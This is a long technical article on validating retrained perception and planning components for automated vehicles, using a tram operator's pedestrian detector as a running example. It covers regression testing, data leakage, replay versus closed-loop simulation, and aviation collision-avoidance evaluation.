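The December post reports that Waymo's cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure describes the whole service, including its sensors and maps, so it cannot show how much the Critic contributed. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the company's long head start gives it an advantage under the safety standards it favours.

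Published projects are easier to check. *DriveJudge* (2026) trained a critic on clips that people had labelled as reasonable or unreasonable driving, and measured how well the critic told the two apart. *World Engine* released its code, so others can repeat its experiments on public data, but not its tests on a production system. In those tests, retraining cut simulated collisions by up to 45.5%, and the car then drove 200 kilometres without a takeover. That drive is too short to be strong evidence, since at 95% confidence it is consistent with a takeover rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

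### Why copying the drivers is not enough

Waymo generates manoeuvres that are better than the logged ones, because a logged action may be a poor one to copy. The tram operator would face the same problem if it trained a model to brake whenever its drivers had braked, to avoid labelling, because the model would learn the drivers' habits, including late braking.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving While Deployed*, using 11,162 recordings in which a person took over from an automated driving system in China. Some people took over too late, and others took over when they didn't need to. A model that copies a late correction learns to react late, and one that copies a needless takeover may learn to avoid a manoeuvre that was fine.

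The team therefore shifted each correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds and added variations of the model's own plans. A second model, trained on normal driving and the takeovers, scored these alternatives. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best alternative replaced the recorded path as the training target if it scored higher by a set margin. The original driving model passed 70.9% of 587 test scenes, the model trained to copy the recorded paths passed 75.3%, and the one trained on the corrected targets passed 81.6%. The tests were simulations in which other road users followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car.

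Logs also contain few recoveries from mistakes. If a learned braking system reacts one second later than a driver would at 36 km/h, the tram is ten metres closer to the obstacle and still at full speed. Few drivers in the archive were in that position, so the system has hardly any examples of how to respond. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) attributes systematic failures in traffic-prediction models to a similar scarcity of dangerous situations in recorded driving.

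One long-standing remedy, known as DAgger, is to let the model act and have an expert label the situations it gets into. Another is to add examples of recovering from mistakes, but the mistakes have to resemble the model's own. *LaWanle* (2026) retrained a driving model on recovery data, and the retrained model coped better when the simulator pushed the car off course. On 57 ordinary turns it drove by itself, it did no better overall than a control model and left the road more often.

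A model may also learn to rely on a by-product of an action instead of its cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the classic example of a model whose input shows both the road and the dashboard. The dashboard's brake light is on in most frames where the driver is braking, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts recorded braking well but may never start braking by itself.

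Removing a misleading signal does not always help. The learned drone controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) tended to repeat its last speed command. When the developers withheld that command, the controller relied on the measured speed instead. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes such shortcuts as an open problem for driving models.

The tram operator avoids much of this by labelling what was on the track instead of what the driver did. But its choice of clips can create a new shortcut. A tram's front dips when it brakes, which tilts the camera. If nearly all pictures of people on the track come from hard braking, and nearly all pictures of a clear track come from the random sample, the detector could learn to associate a tilted view with a person. The operator should include frames from before the brakes went on, and braking clips in which the track was clear.

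### Losses after retraining

Retraining can also make a component fail on cases it used to get right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses "positive flip" for a case that changes from wrong to right and "negative flip" for the reverse. The change in an overall score reflects only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips. In Ren and colleagues' results, copying the drivers raised the total number of scenes passed (converted here from percentages) but lowered the number passed in two of the five conditions.

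| Test scenes | Total | Original model | Copying the drivers | Corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |

The loss of one scene in the third row is little evidence of a decline. Whether the net loss of five cut-in scenes matters depends on how many scenes changed in each direction. If the new model failed five scenes that the old model passed and fixed none, the chance of such a one-sided result without a real decline would be about 3%. If it newly failed 15 and fixed ten, the chance of at least 15 failures among the 25 changes would be about 21%. Engineers should therefore store the result for every scene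 as well as the totals.

A per-condition regression test compares the old and retrained versions in each condition and blocks a release if performance in any condition worsens by more than a set limit. Suppose the tram operator retrains its detector with many night clips. The miss rate at night falls from 20% to 10%, but the daytime rate rises from 5% to 7%. With 30% of service at night, the overall rate still falls from 9.5% to 7.9%. A test of the overall rate would therefore approve the release, while a limit of one percentage point per condition would block it.

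Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will fail in 64% of releases that changed nothing. The operator can repeat a failed test on fresh clips to check whether the failure was an accident. Conditions with only a handful of clips are a bigger concern, because even a large drop in performance could go unnoticed.

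The limits also have to cover the right behaviour. Luo and colleagues accepted a retrained model only if it braked unnecessarily in at most 10% of cases, stayed stopped in at least 70% of the cases that required it, and had an error on ordinary driving no more than 10% above the original model's. When they left out the training scenes in which a parked vehicle hid nobody, the share of predictions that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, because the model slowed down almost everywhere. In test scenes without a pedestrian, its forward progress fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is normal.

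On the test scenes, this model would still have met all three limits, with 5% unnecessary braking, 97% of stops held and an error 3.6% above the original model's. The problem showed in the fall in progress, the rise in unnecessary braking from 0.3% to 5%, and the drop from 0.165 to 0.035 in the score for braking harder once a pedestrian appeared. A tram operator should likewise check how a new detector would affect journey times, since it could make trams crawl past every parked van.

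A test that only scores predictions on recorded images can miss a drop in performance, even if it covers a good set of conditions. One of Luo and colleagues' models avoided the pedestrian in 26.1% of such predictions before retraining and 57.9% afterwards. But when the model controlled a simulated car, its collision rate rose from 35.6% before retraining to 74.9% afterwards. Further training in which the model controlled the car reduced the rate to 12.3%.

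Preventing every new error may leave little room for improvement. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a classifier of car images at Fujitsu by changing only a few of its parameters and penalising each new error. They tested 66 settings, ten times each. A heavier penalty reduced both new errors and repairs. When they allowed no new errors on the training and test images, they sometimes corrected the classification of only one image or none, and they still could not guarantee that there would be no new errors on unseen images.

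The tram operator therefore has to decide before retraining which drops in performance it can accept. It might require each new version to detect the boy behind the van at least as early as the previous version did, but allow it to miss a few more people standing well clear of the rails.

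## Testing a new version by replaying recordings

The operator can run the old and retrained detectors on the same clip and compare the frames in which they first report the boy behind the van. This shows whether the retrained detector finds him at least as early as the old one did. In this kind of test, called replay or open-loop testing, the component receives recorded inputs and its outputs cannot change what comes next. Replay is cheap, puts nobody at risk and gives the same result every time. But the result is misleading if the detector was trained on much the same pictures, or if its output would have changed the scene.

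### The replay procedure

*A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, the standards organisation ASAM's guide to testing driver assistance and automated driving, divides the work roughly as follows.

1. The requirements engineer and the test manager define what the component must achieve to pass, such as a percentage of objects detected, and state its operating conditions.
2. The test designer searches the archive for recordings made in those conditions, sorts them into categories and creates test cases for each category.
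3. The designer selects the version to test and decides whether to run it on ordinary computers (software replay) or on the chip that the vehicle will carry (hardware replay).
4. The test engineer runs the tests, preferably many at once, and compares the outputs with the ground truth.
5. A report brings together the results, logs and details of each run, and a viewer lets engineers inspect the failures.

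The team sets the pass mark before replaying the recordings, because after seeing the results it could choose one that the component meets. The pass mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose the detector must miss fewer than 5% of people on the track by day, and the operator has 200 independent test cases. With ten misses, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be between about 2% and 9%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the operator could allow at most four misses. Each category needs its own limit, as in the regression tests after retraining.

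Standards give little help with these choices. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for choosing the criteria, scenarios and reference data of a perception test. The draft it reviewed of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, called for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

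ASAM prefers software replay early in development because it is easy to run in parallel. With 100 computers working at normal playback speed, the operator could replay its 3,000 random hours in 30 hours, while a single tram computer would need 125 days. Hardware replay comes later and can reveal timing problems. Suppose the tram's chip needs 0.1 seconds per frame, but the camera delivers a frame every 0.067 seconds. In service the detector would have to skip a third of the frames, but a software replay that waits for each result would process them all. In either kind of replay, engineers can also insert faults, such as missing frames, to see how the detector responds.

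### Test pictures in the training set

The trams film the same streets every day, which makes data leakage hard to avoid. Suppose the operator puts a random 70% of all frames into the training set and tests on the rest. For a test frame in the middle of a clip, there is a 91% chance that at least one adjacent frame is in the training set. Adjacent frames are only a fifteenth of a second apart, so the detector can score well by memorizing the training frames.

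Engineers do make this mistake. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at one carmaker. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, in industry or in academic projects, and most blamed how the data had been split. One had pooled images from several cars and split them 70/30 at random. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said they caught it long before production. The two design engineers and two verification engineers had never encountered it in their own work, although verification engineers have to judge the finished component. These accounts show that leakage happens easily, but ten people at one company are too few to show how common it is.

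*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, measured the effect. They trained a detector on five driving sequences and tested it on two others, all from different places. Its mean average precision was 0.486. They then copied randomly chosen test images into the training set, each time removing the same number of training images to keep its size constant. With no change to the detector's design, the score rose to 0.595 when 10% of the test images were copied, 0.701 with 30% and 0.835 with all of them.

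They also used this effect to check for existing leakage. If copying 10% or 20% of the test images into the training set barely raises the score, the training set probably already contained similar images. On KITTI, the street scenes mentioned earlier, copying 10% raised the score only from 0.852 to 0.856, and the team then found many training images that were nearly identical to test images. A score already close to its maximum would also barely rise, so an engineer still has to look at the images.

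A more direct check is to count near-duplicates with perceptual hashes. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, defines

leakage rate = test images with a near-duplicate in training / all test images

The rate was 0.75 for a random split and zero when the developers kept each group of near-duplicates together. *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets* (Babu, Staron and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of the test images in KITTI and 5% of those in ZOD, another driving dataset, have almost identical training images. In four other datasets, practically none do. Hashing cannot find every link, though. One interviewed engineer described recordings that look different because they show the same place from opposite directions.

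### Splitting by trip, time or place

How data is split can affect a score more than most changes to a model do. *Impact of Image Data Splitting on the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from 0.118 to 0.943 for the same type of network, depending on how the team divided one set of driving images. The team judged splits by sequences from different places to be the most objective. The tram operator's main choices are as follows.

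| Unit of the split | What training and test sets can still share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Almost everything | Little of practical use |
| Trip | The street, and a parked van that the next tram also films | Performance on other trips in the same period |
| Time, such as whole months | The street, its buildings and regular passengers | Future service on the existing lines |
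| Place | Weather, season and types of vehicle | Service on a new line or a rebuilt street |

Even a split by time can leave a lot of leakage. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for software that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting. The score was 17.65 decibels when the test frames were chosen at random, 17.28 when they were later frames of the same scenes, and 16.16 when they came from new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the score's inflation relative to new scenes.

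In driving, the best-known evidence comes from online mapping, in which a model draws the lane markings, road edges and crossings around a car from its sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined two datasets whose creators had split them into training and test sets by time. The cars had driven the same streets repeatedly, so many test images were taken within five metres of a training image. The study then divided the data by place and retrained several models. These are the results for one of them, MapTRv2, in mean average precision (percent).

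| Dataset | Test images within 5 m of a training image, original split | Score, original split | Score, new places in the same cities | Score, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Models trained on the original split could draw lane markings hidden behind trucks, apparently because they had memorized the street. Leakage also made extra data look more useful than it was. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by no more than 0.7 on the place-separated one. A team that relied on the original split would have processed the extra frames for almost no improvement on new streets.

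The drop from 72.7 to 26.2 may exaggerate the effect of memory, because the two scores come from different test images and the new ones could be harder. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, avoided this problem using NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 100 on recorded scenes. They trained each planner once on the original split, in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, and once on a split that separates training and test scenes by place. They compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training.

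The place-separated versions of three planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, while that of a planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive had the largest drop. Its score was 6.9 points lower where one of the original training drives had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points lower elsewhere. It failed completely in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%.

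Poh and colleagues discuss some contrary evidence from Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one planner's score. That test included re-rendered views from beside the recorded path, a technique known as pseudo-simulation. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other planners, both scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh. It is still unclear whether memorizing a place also helps in re-rendered scenes.

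Having the same places in the training and test data probably matters less for obstacle detection than for mapping, because people move, while road markings stay in place. *MapLightning* (2026) therefore separates places for its mapping tests but keeps the original nuScenes split for object detection. A tram's obstacle detector could still learn what each bend looks like when empty and report anything unfamiliar, which would work well until roadworks changed the view.

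The trams will keep running on the same streets, so the operator has good reason to base its main score on a split by time. It should leave some weeks between the training and test periods so that a van parked for days doesn't appear in both. A second test on streets withheld from training would show how much the detector depends on familiar surroundings. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a dataset split by location in this way, with test scenes at least 50 metres from the others. A camera can see further than that on straight track, so the operator would do better to put the boundary at a bend.

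*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark that already splits its data by location. It divides 2,500 images taken from trains into 1,500 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and no location appears in more than one set. The correct answers for the test images are not published; developers upload their model's predictions and receive a score.

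### How a test set wears out

One interviewed engineer attributed leakage to repeatedly re-splitting the data. If the operator draws a new random 70/30 split of its clips before each round of retraining, about 70% of the new test clips were in the previous training set. A new version that starts from the old one's parameters therefore starts from parameters already trained on those clips. Another engineer recommended an immutable test set, which nobody changes or trains on.

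But a fixed test set gradually loses its value, even if no test clip enters training. Suppose engineers try 100 versions that all have a true miss rate of 10%, and test them on 400 people. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would miss only about 6% of them by luck, and the team would release it as an improvement. The test set also loses value if the retraining cycle starts from failures on the test clips, because the next version then improves more on the test than on the street. Engineers should look for failures in the validation set instead.

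*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the size of test set that guards against this. If T versions are fixed before anyone sees a result, the number of independent test cases needed is

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in a measured rate, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the T measurements has a larger error. For an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance, testing one version takes about 18,400 cases and testing 20 versions takes about 33,400. The formula no longer holds if each version depends on the previous result. The simplest safe method is then to collect a fresh set of 33,400 cases for each of the 20 versions, or 668,000 in all. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, the statistical guarantee for a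 reused set can disappear once developers have tested as many versions as the set has cases.

Results on large benchmarks have been much better than this worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that developers had reused for years. Scores fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, so reuse had caused little or no overfitting. One explanation is that successive models make many of the same mistakes, so one is less likely to outscore another by luck. But those benchmarks each have at least 10,000 test images, while a tram operator's category for fog at night might contain only 30 people. A few rounds of tuning could fit the detector to those 30.

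A test set can be reused more times when developers learn less from each test. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which concerns updates to medical software, proposes releasing coarser results, such as only whether a version passed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a mechanism that answers developers' questions about the test data while limiting what the answers reveal. Both methods make it harder to find out why a version failed.

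The tram operator has an easier remedy, because its fleet records about 500 new braking clips a month. It can keep some of them as a new test set and use the old test set for validation, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends for repeated competitions. Once engineers have studied the clip of the boy and the van, it should no longer count towards the estimated miss rate, but it can still show that an old fault has returned.

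### When replay is valid

Replay reproduces what would have happened in service only if the component's output does not affect its next input. Perception components often meet this condition. For example, a camera takes the same next picture whether or not the detector reported a person in the previous one, at least until something acts on the report.

Suppose the driver began to brake 1.2 seconds after the boy's head came into view. If the new detector reports the boy after 0.4 seconds, the measurement is valid, because nothing before that moment depended on the detector. Another version might report him only after 3.2 seconds, when the tram in the clip has been braking for two seconds. At a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the tram is then five metres further back than it would have been if the driver had not braked. The clip cannot show whether this version would have detected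 the boy from a tram that had not slowed down.

A detector can also fail the condition without any braking. If the camera adjusts its brightness to suit a person the detector has found, a version that finds the person earlier would receive different pictures from those in the recording.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) explains when recordings can support a mathematical proof of safety. It divides an automated car into sensing, planning and actuation, and states an assumption about each part and about the car's surroundings.

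| Part | Assumption in their example |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Pedestrians cross no faster than a set speed |
| Sensing | The error in a pedestrian's position stays within a limit, and a person ahead of the car never appears to be behind it |
| Planning | The car requests full braking whenever its situation is not safe |
| Actuation | The car's actual acceleration exceeds the requested value by no more than a set amount |

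Software then has to prove that a car meeting all these assumptions never hits a pedestrian. The proof covers the interaction between the car and the pedestrian, so engineers can check the sensing assumption separately, largely on recordings, provided that the people in the recordings behave as the proof assumes. If a tram operator assumed that nobody crosses faster than 3 metres per second, a clip of a cyclist crossing at 6 would not meet this condition, and would show that the assumption is wrong for that street. The recordings also remain usable when the planning software changes.

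The method also sets a pass criterion for replay. In Krook and colleagues' example, a pedestrian appears once in 1,000 hours on one type of road, and the car may have at most one low-speed collision in 100,000 hours. At most 1% of encounters may therefore end in such a collision, and that limit covers failures in sensing, planning and actuation combined. If half of the 1% were allocated to sensing, the developers would need about 600 independent encounters without a sensing failure to show with 95% confidence that sensing meets its 0.5% limit. The paper illustrates the argument without test data and does not validate its assumption about pedestrians.

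A planner usually fails the condition for replay, because its output determines where the vehicle will be when it takes its next picture. Krook and colleagues can check much of their planning rule on recorded inputs only because the rule is simple and the proof covers its consequences. A learned planner normally has neither a simple rule nor such a proof. Actuation needs closed-loop tests even in their scheme.

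### Replay scores and actual driving

Developers still test planners on recordings because closed-loop tests take hours and their results vary between runs. The traditional score is the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. This score can penalise good decisions, such as braking earlier than a driver who reacted late.

NAVSIM instead checks a four-second plan against rules, while other road users follow their recorded paths. Its score (before conversion to a 0–100 scale) is

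score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the vehicle's fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms are time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). A plan that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks on every other term scores 0.92, while one that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

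*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of score with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where traffic reacts to the car. Using published results, it calculates rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

| Replay measure | Planners compared | Rank correlation with closed-loop score | p-value |
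|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the logged path | 7 | −0.36 | 0.43 |
| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

A smaller distance is supposed to be better, so a useful distance measure would have a correlation near −1. With only seven planners, a correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude is at least about 0.79, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Recalculating from the seven published pairs gives −0.14 instead of −0.36, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.7. These results don't support relying on distance from the logged path, but there are too few data to prove that it is useless.

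The NAVSIM result is stronger, although its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Three of the 28 pairs of planners were in the opposite order in closed-loop driving. SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, was in two of these pairs. It ranked third of eight on replay but fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to cautious driving, for which Bench2Drive deducts points. Chance may also have contributed, since repeated runs of one planner can differ by about five points and the planners in the reversed pairs were six to nine points apart.

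The two correlations are not a direct comparison of the measures, because only three planners appear in both sets of results and the closed-loop tests treated slow driving differently. Both correlations also compare replay with a simulator, so neither shows how well replay predicts driving on real roads.

The planners differed in their sensors, training data and design, whereas the tram operator wants to compare successive versions of one braking program. Replay may predict better for such similar versions. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo that found a regular relationship between replay error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not between families. Until the operator has tried several of its own versions in both replay and closed-loop tests, it can use replay to discard clearly poor versions, but should not choose between two good ones by a small difference in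 score.

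## Simulating what would have happened if the system had acted differently

Suppose the retrained detector detects the boy behind the van 0.4 seconds after his head comes into view and applies the brakes at once, 0.8 seconds before the driver did. At 36 km/h, the tram would begin to slow 8 metres earlier, and every later frame of the clip would show the street from the wrong place. The boy's recorded movements might be wrong too, because a child who sees a tram slowing down may run on instead of stepping back.

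To find out what would have happened, engineers need closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what it encounters next. Methods range from recalculating only the vehicle's own movement, with everything else taken from the recording, to generating the whole scene. Generating more of the scene lets engineers investigate more questions, but the answers rely less on what the cameras recorded.

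### Re-running a short event

For the tram, a simple re-run needs only the recorded positions and some arithmetic. At a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the tram takes 20 metres to brake to a stop from 36 km/h. Engineers can also vary the event, for example by placing the boy 25 metres ahead of the tram when he appears. If he stayed on the track, braking on the detector's report would stop the tram after 24 metres, one metre short of him. If the tram braked only when the driver did, it would hit him at about 21 km/h. A delay of 0.1 seconds between the detector's report and the brakes would use up the remaining metre, so the result depends on accurate timing.

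Waymo published a comparison of this kind after one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how she got out of a car in a queue near a school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas the company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so by these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the predicted energy.

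The comparison starts at the moment the girl appeared, with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that a careful driver would have adjusted earlier to the chaos of school drop-off. A rough calculation supports him. Braking hard enough to slow a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would bring a car travelling at just under 16 mph to a stop in the same distance. The limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before it. This calculation assumes the published speeds are exact and ignores that a slower car would have arrived when the girl was somewhere else, but it shows that the choice of starting point can matter as much as the reaction time.

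Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a new reference model of a careful, competent driver. It is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026), a joint project with Delft University of Technology. A better driver model resolves Koopman's objection only if the comparison also begins before the hazard appears.

### Rendering nearby viewpoints

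The tram calculation could use the detector's reaction time from a replay, but testing what the system does next requires images from positions the vehicle never reached.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) generates these pictures before the test begins. A planner first receives a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A program moves the car along this plan and scores the result, much as NAVSIM does. The planner then receives pictures rendered from other positions the car might have reached by then. These positions are up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position and at five-metre intervals along the road. The planner makes another four-second plan from each one.

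The rendered views closest to the end of the first plan count most. If d is the distance in metres between a view and that end point, the view's weight is

weight = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.1))

The final score is the first score multiplied by the weighted average of the others. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 on the real scene, and only two rendered views lie near the end of its plan. It scores 1 on the view 0.1 metres away, which gets 68% of the weight, and 0.5 on the view 0.4 metres away, which gets 32%. The weighted average is 0.84, so the final score is about 0.76. A planner that does well on the recorded path but cannot recover from a small deviation therefore loses points.

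Cao and colleagues compared their test's scores for 83 planners with results from an eight-second closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for a test without the rendered views, so the two tests account for about 80% and 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R²). The improvement is modest, but the method needs less computation than the closed-loop simulation because it calls the planner about 13 times per scene instead of 80.

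However, the 83 planners received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of images, so this comparison did not test the rendering. To test it, the team gave a camera-based planner re-rendered versions of real scenes. Its score for marking roads, pavements and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, while its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. A planner may cope with blurred outlines, but the tram's detector has to find the top of a boy's head. Cao and colleagues also state that they have not shown a correlation with driving on real roads.

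The tram's case is simpler in one respect, because a tram that brakes earlier can only be further back on the same rails, and the original tram filmed the street from each of those points a moment earlier. The software would still have to combine that earlier view with the boy's later position.

### Road users who react

In pseudo-simulation, other vehicles adjust their speed to the gap ahead by a fixed rule, while pedestrians follow their recorded paths. In many simulators, other road users don't react to the tested car at all. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 junctions in Beijing in the CARLA simulator and fills them with traffic from 800 recorded scenes. The tested car drives itself, but all other traffic repeats the recording. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, a vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

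Yu and colleagues chose this method partly because simulating reactions for so many road users would be slow, and partly because they consider existing models of reactive traffic immature. These models often imitate recorded paths without considering what each road user can see, and they can become unstable at busy junctions. No robust criteria exist for deciding whether a simulated interaction is realistic.

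The project does deal well with a different problem, that of road users hidden from a car, because its cameras were mounted high above the junctions and could record them. The tram's clip does not show where the boy stood before his head appeared, so anyone simulating the scene from a different viewpoint would have to guess his position. A camera on a pole at the tram stop might have recorded him.

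When nobody knows how a person would have reacted, the operator can simulate several reactions and report the range of outcomes. For the boy, these reactions might include stopping, stepping back and running on. If the system avoids him in every case with the new detector, the operator does not need to know how he would have reacted. If running on leads to a collision, engineers should investigate how likely he was to run on before they average the results.

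### Generated worlds

A generative world model produces the next images itself, using patterns learned from large amounts of video. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general model for creating interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, other people's behaviour or the weather to ask, for instance, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

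The reconstruction methods described earlier fail when the simulated route is too different from the original one, because no camera recorded the surfaces that come into view. A generative model can fill them in. Waymo's announcement includes example videos of this but does not report how often the generated parts match reality. If a simulated tram moved far enough for its camera to see behind the van, the model would have to invent what was there, and either an empty pavement or a second child could look realistic.

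Waymo's main argument for the model is that it can simulate situations beyond those in the company's own recordings. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate a tornado or an elephant on the road. Such scenes are useful for finding failures, but they can't provide failure rates because they contain no information about how often a car will encounter these situations.

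### Thirty billion simulated flight hours

Aviation has used recorded encounters to test alternative actions since the 1980s. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or change vertical speed. TCAS follows rules written by experts. Its successor is ACAS X, and the version for airliners is called ACAS Xa.

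*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how ACAS X chooses an advisory. Its developers divided possible situations into a grid of relative altitudes, vertical speeds, previous advisories and times until the aircraft meet. They assigned a large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to an unnecessary or reversed advisory. A program then worked backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up these values in a table and picks the advisory with the lowest. ACAS X is therefore optimised logic, not a neural network, although researchers have studied using networks to compress the table. The way its evaluators used operational data to test it also applies to learned components.

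Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, so no test programme could run long enough to observe enough of them. Developers instead use an encounter model, which generates realistic close encounters. To build the US version, described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) collected about 24 million flight hours of data from more than 120 radars over nine months. They searched the tracks for aircraft that came close to each other and extracted variables such as altitude, speed, approach angle and vertical rate.

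They then fitted Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on others. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would create unrealistic flights. One network generates the starting situation, and another the changes in speed and direction from moment to moment. Each simulated encounter covers about a minute before the closest approach.

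Evaluators run the same encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. They count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and calculate

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

According to Katz and colleagues, the ratio for TCAS in simulations is about 1/8 if one aircraft has it, and about 1/62 if both have it and both pilots respond. Because near-collisions are rare, evaluators often simulate dangerous encounters more frequently than they occur in reality, then weight the results to correct for this. The tram operator corrected for its recording rule in the same way.

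The European version of the model uses more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. In some of the recordings, aircraft had missed each other only because a pilot followed a TCAS advisory. Keeping that manoeuvre would have made the encounter look safe even without a collision avoidance system. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022) removed the effect of advisories wherever the radar data included a message reporting one, as described in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*. To do the same with clips recorded after release, the tram operator will need its stored brake commands.

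EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used this model to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS in encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. When pilots followed their advisories, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% greater than that of TCAS, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot did not respond, it was about 47% greater. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS.

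TCAS was slightly more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It also issued advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the omission. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for European operations and recommended monitoring it in service.

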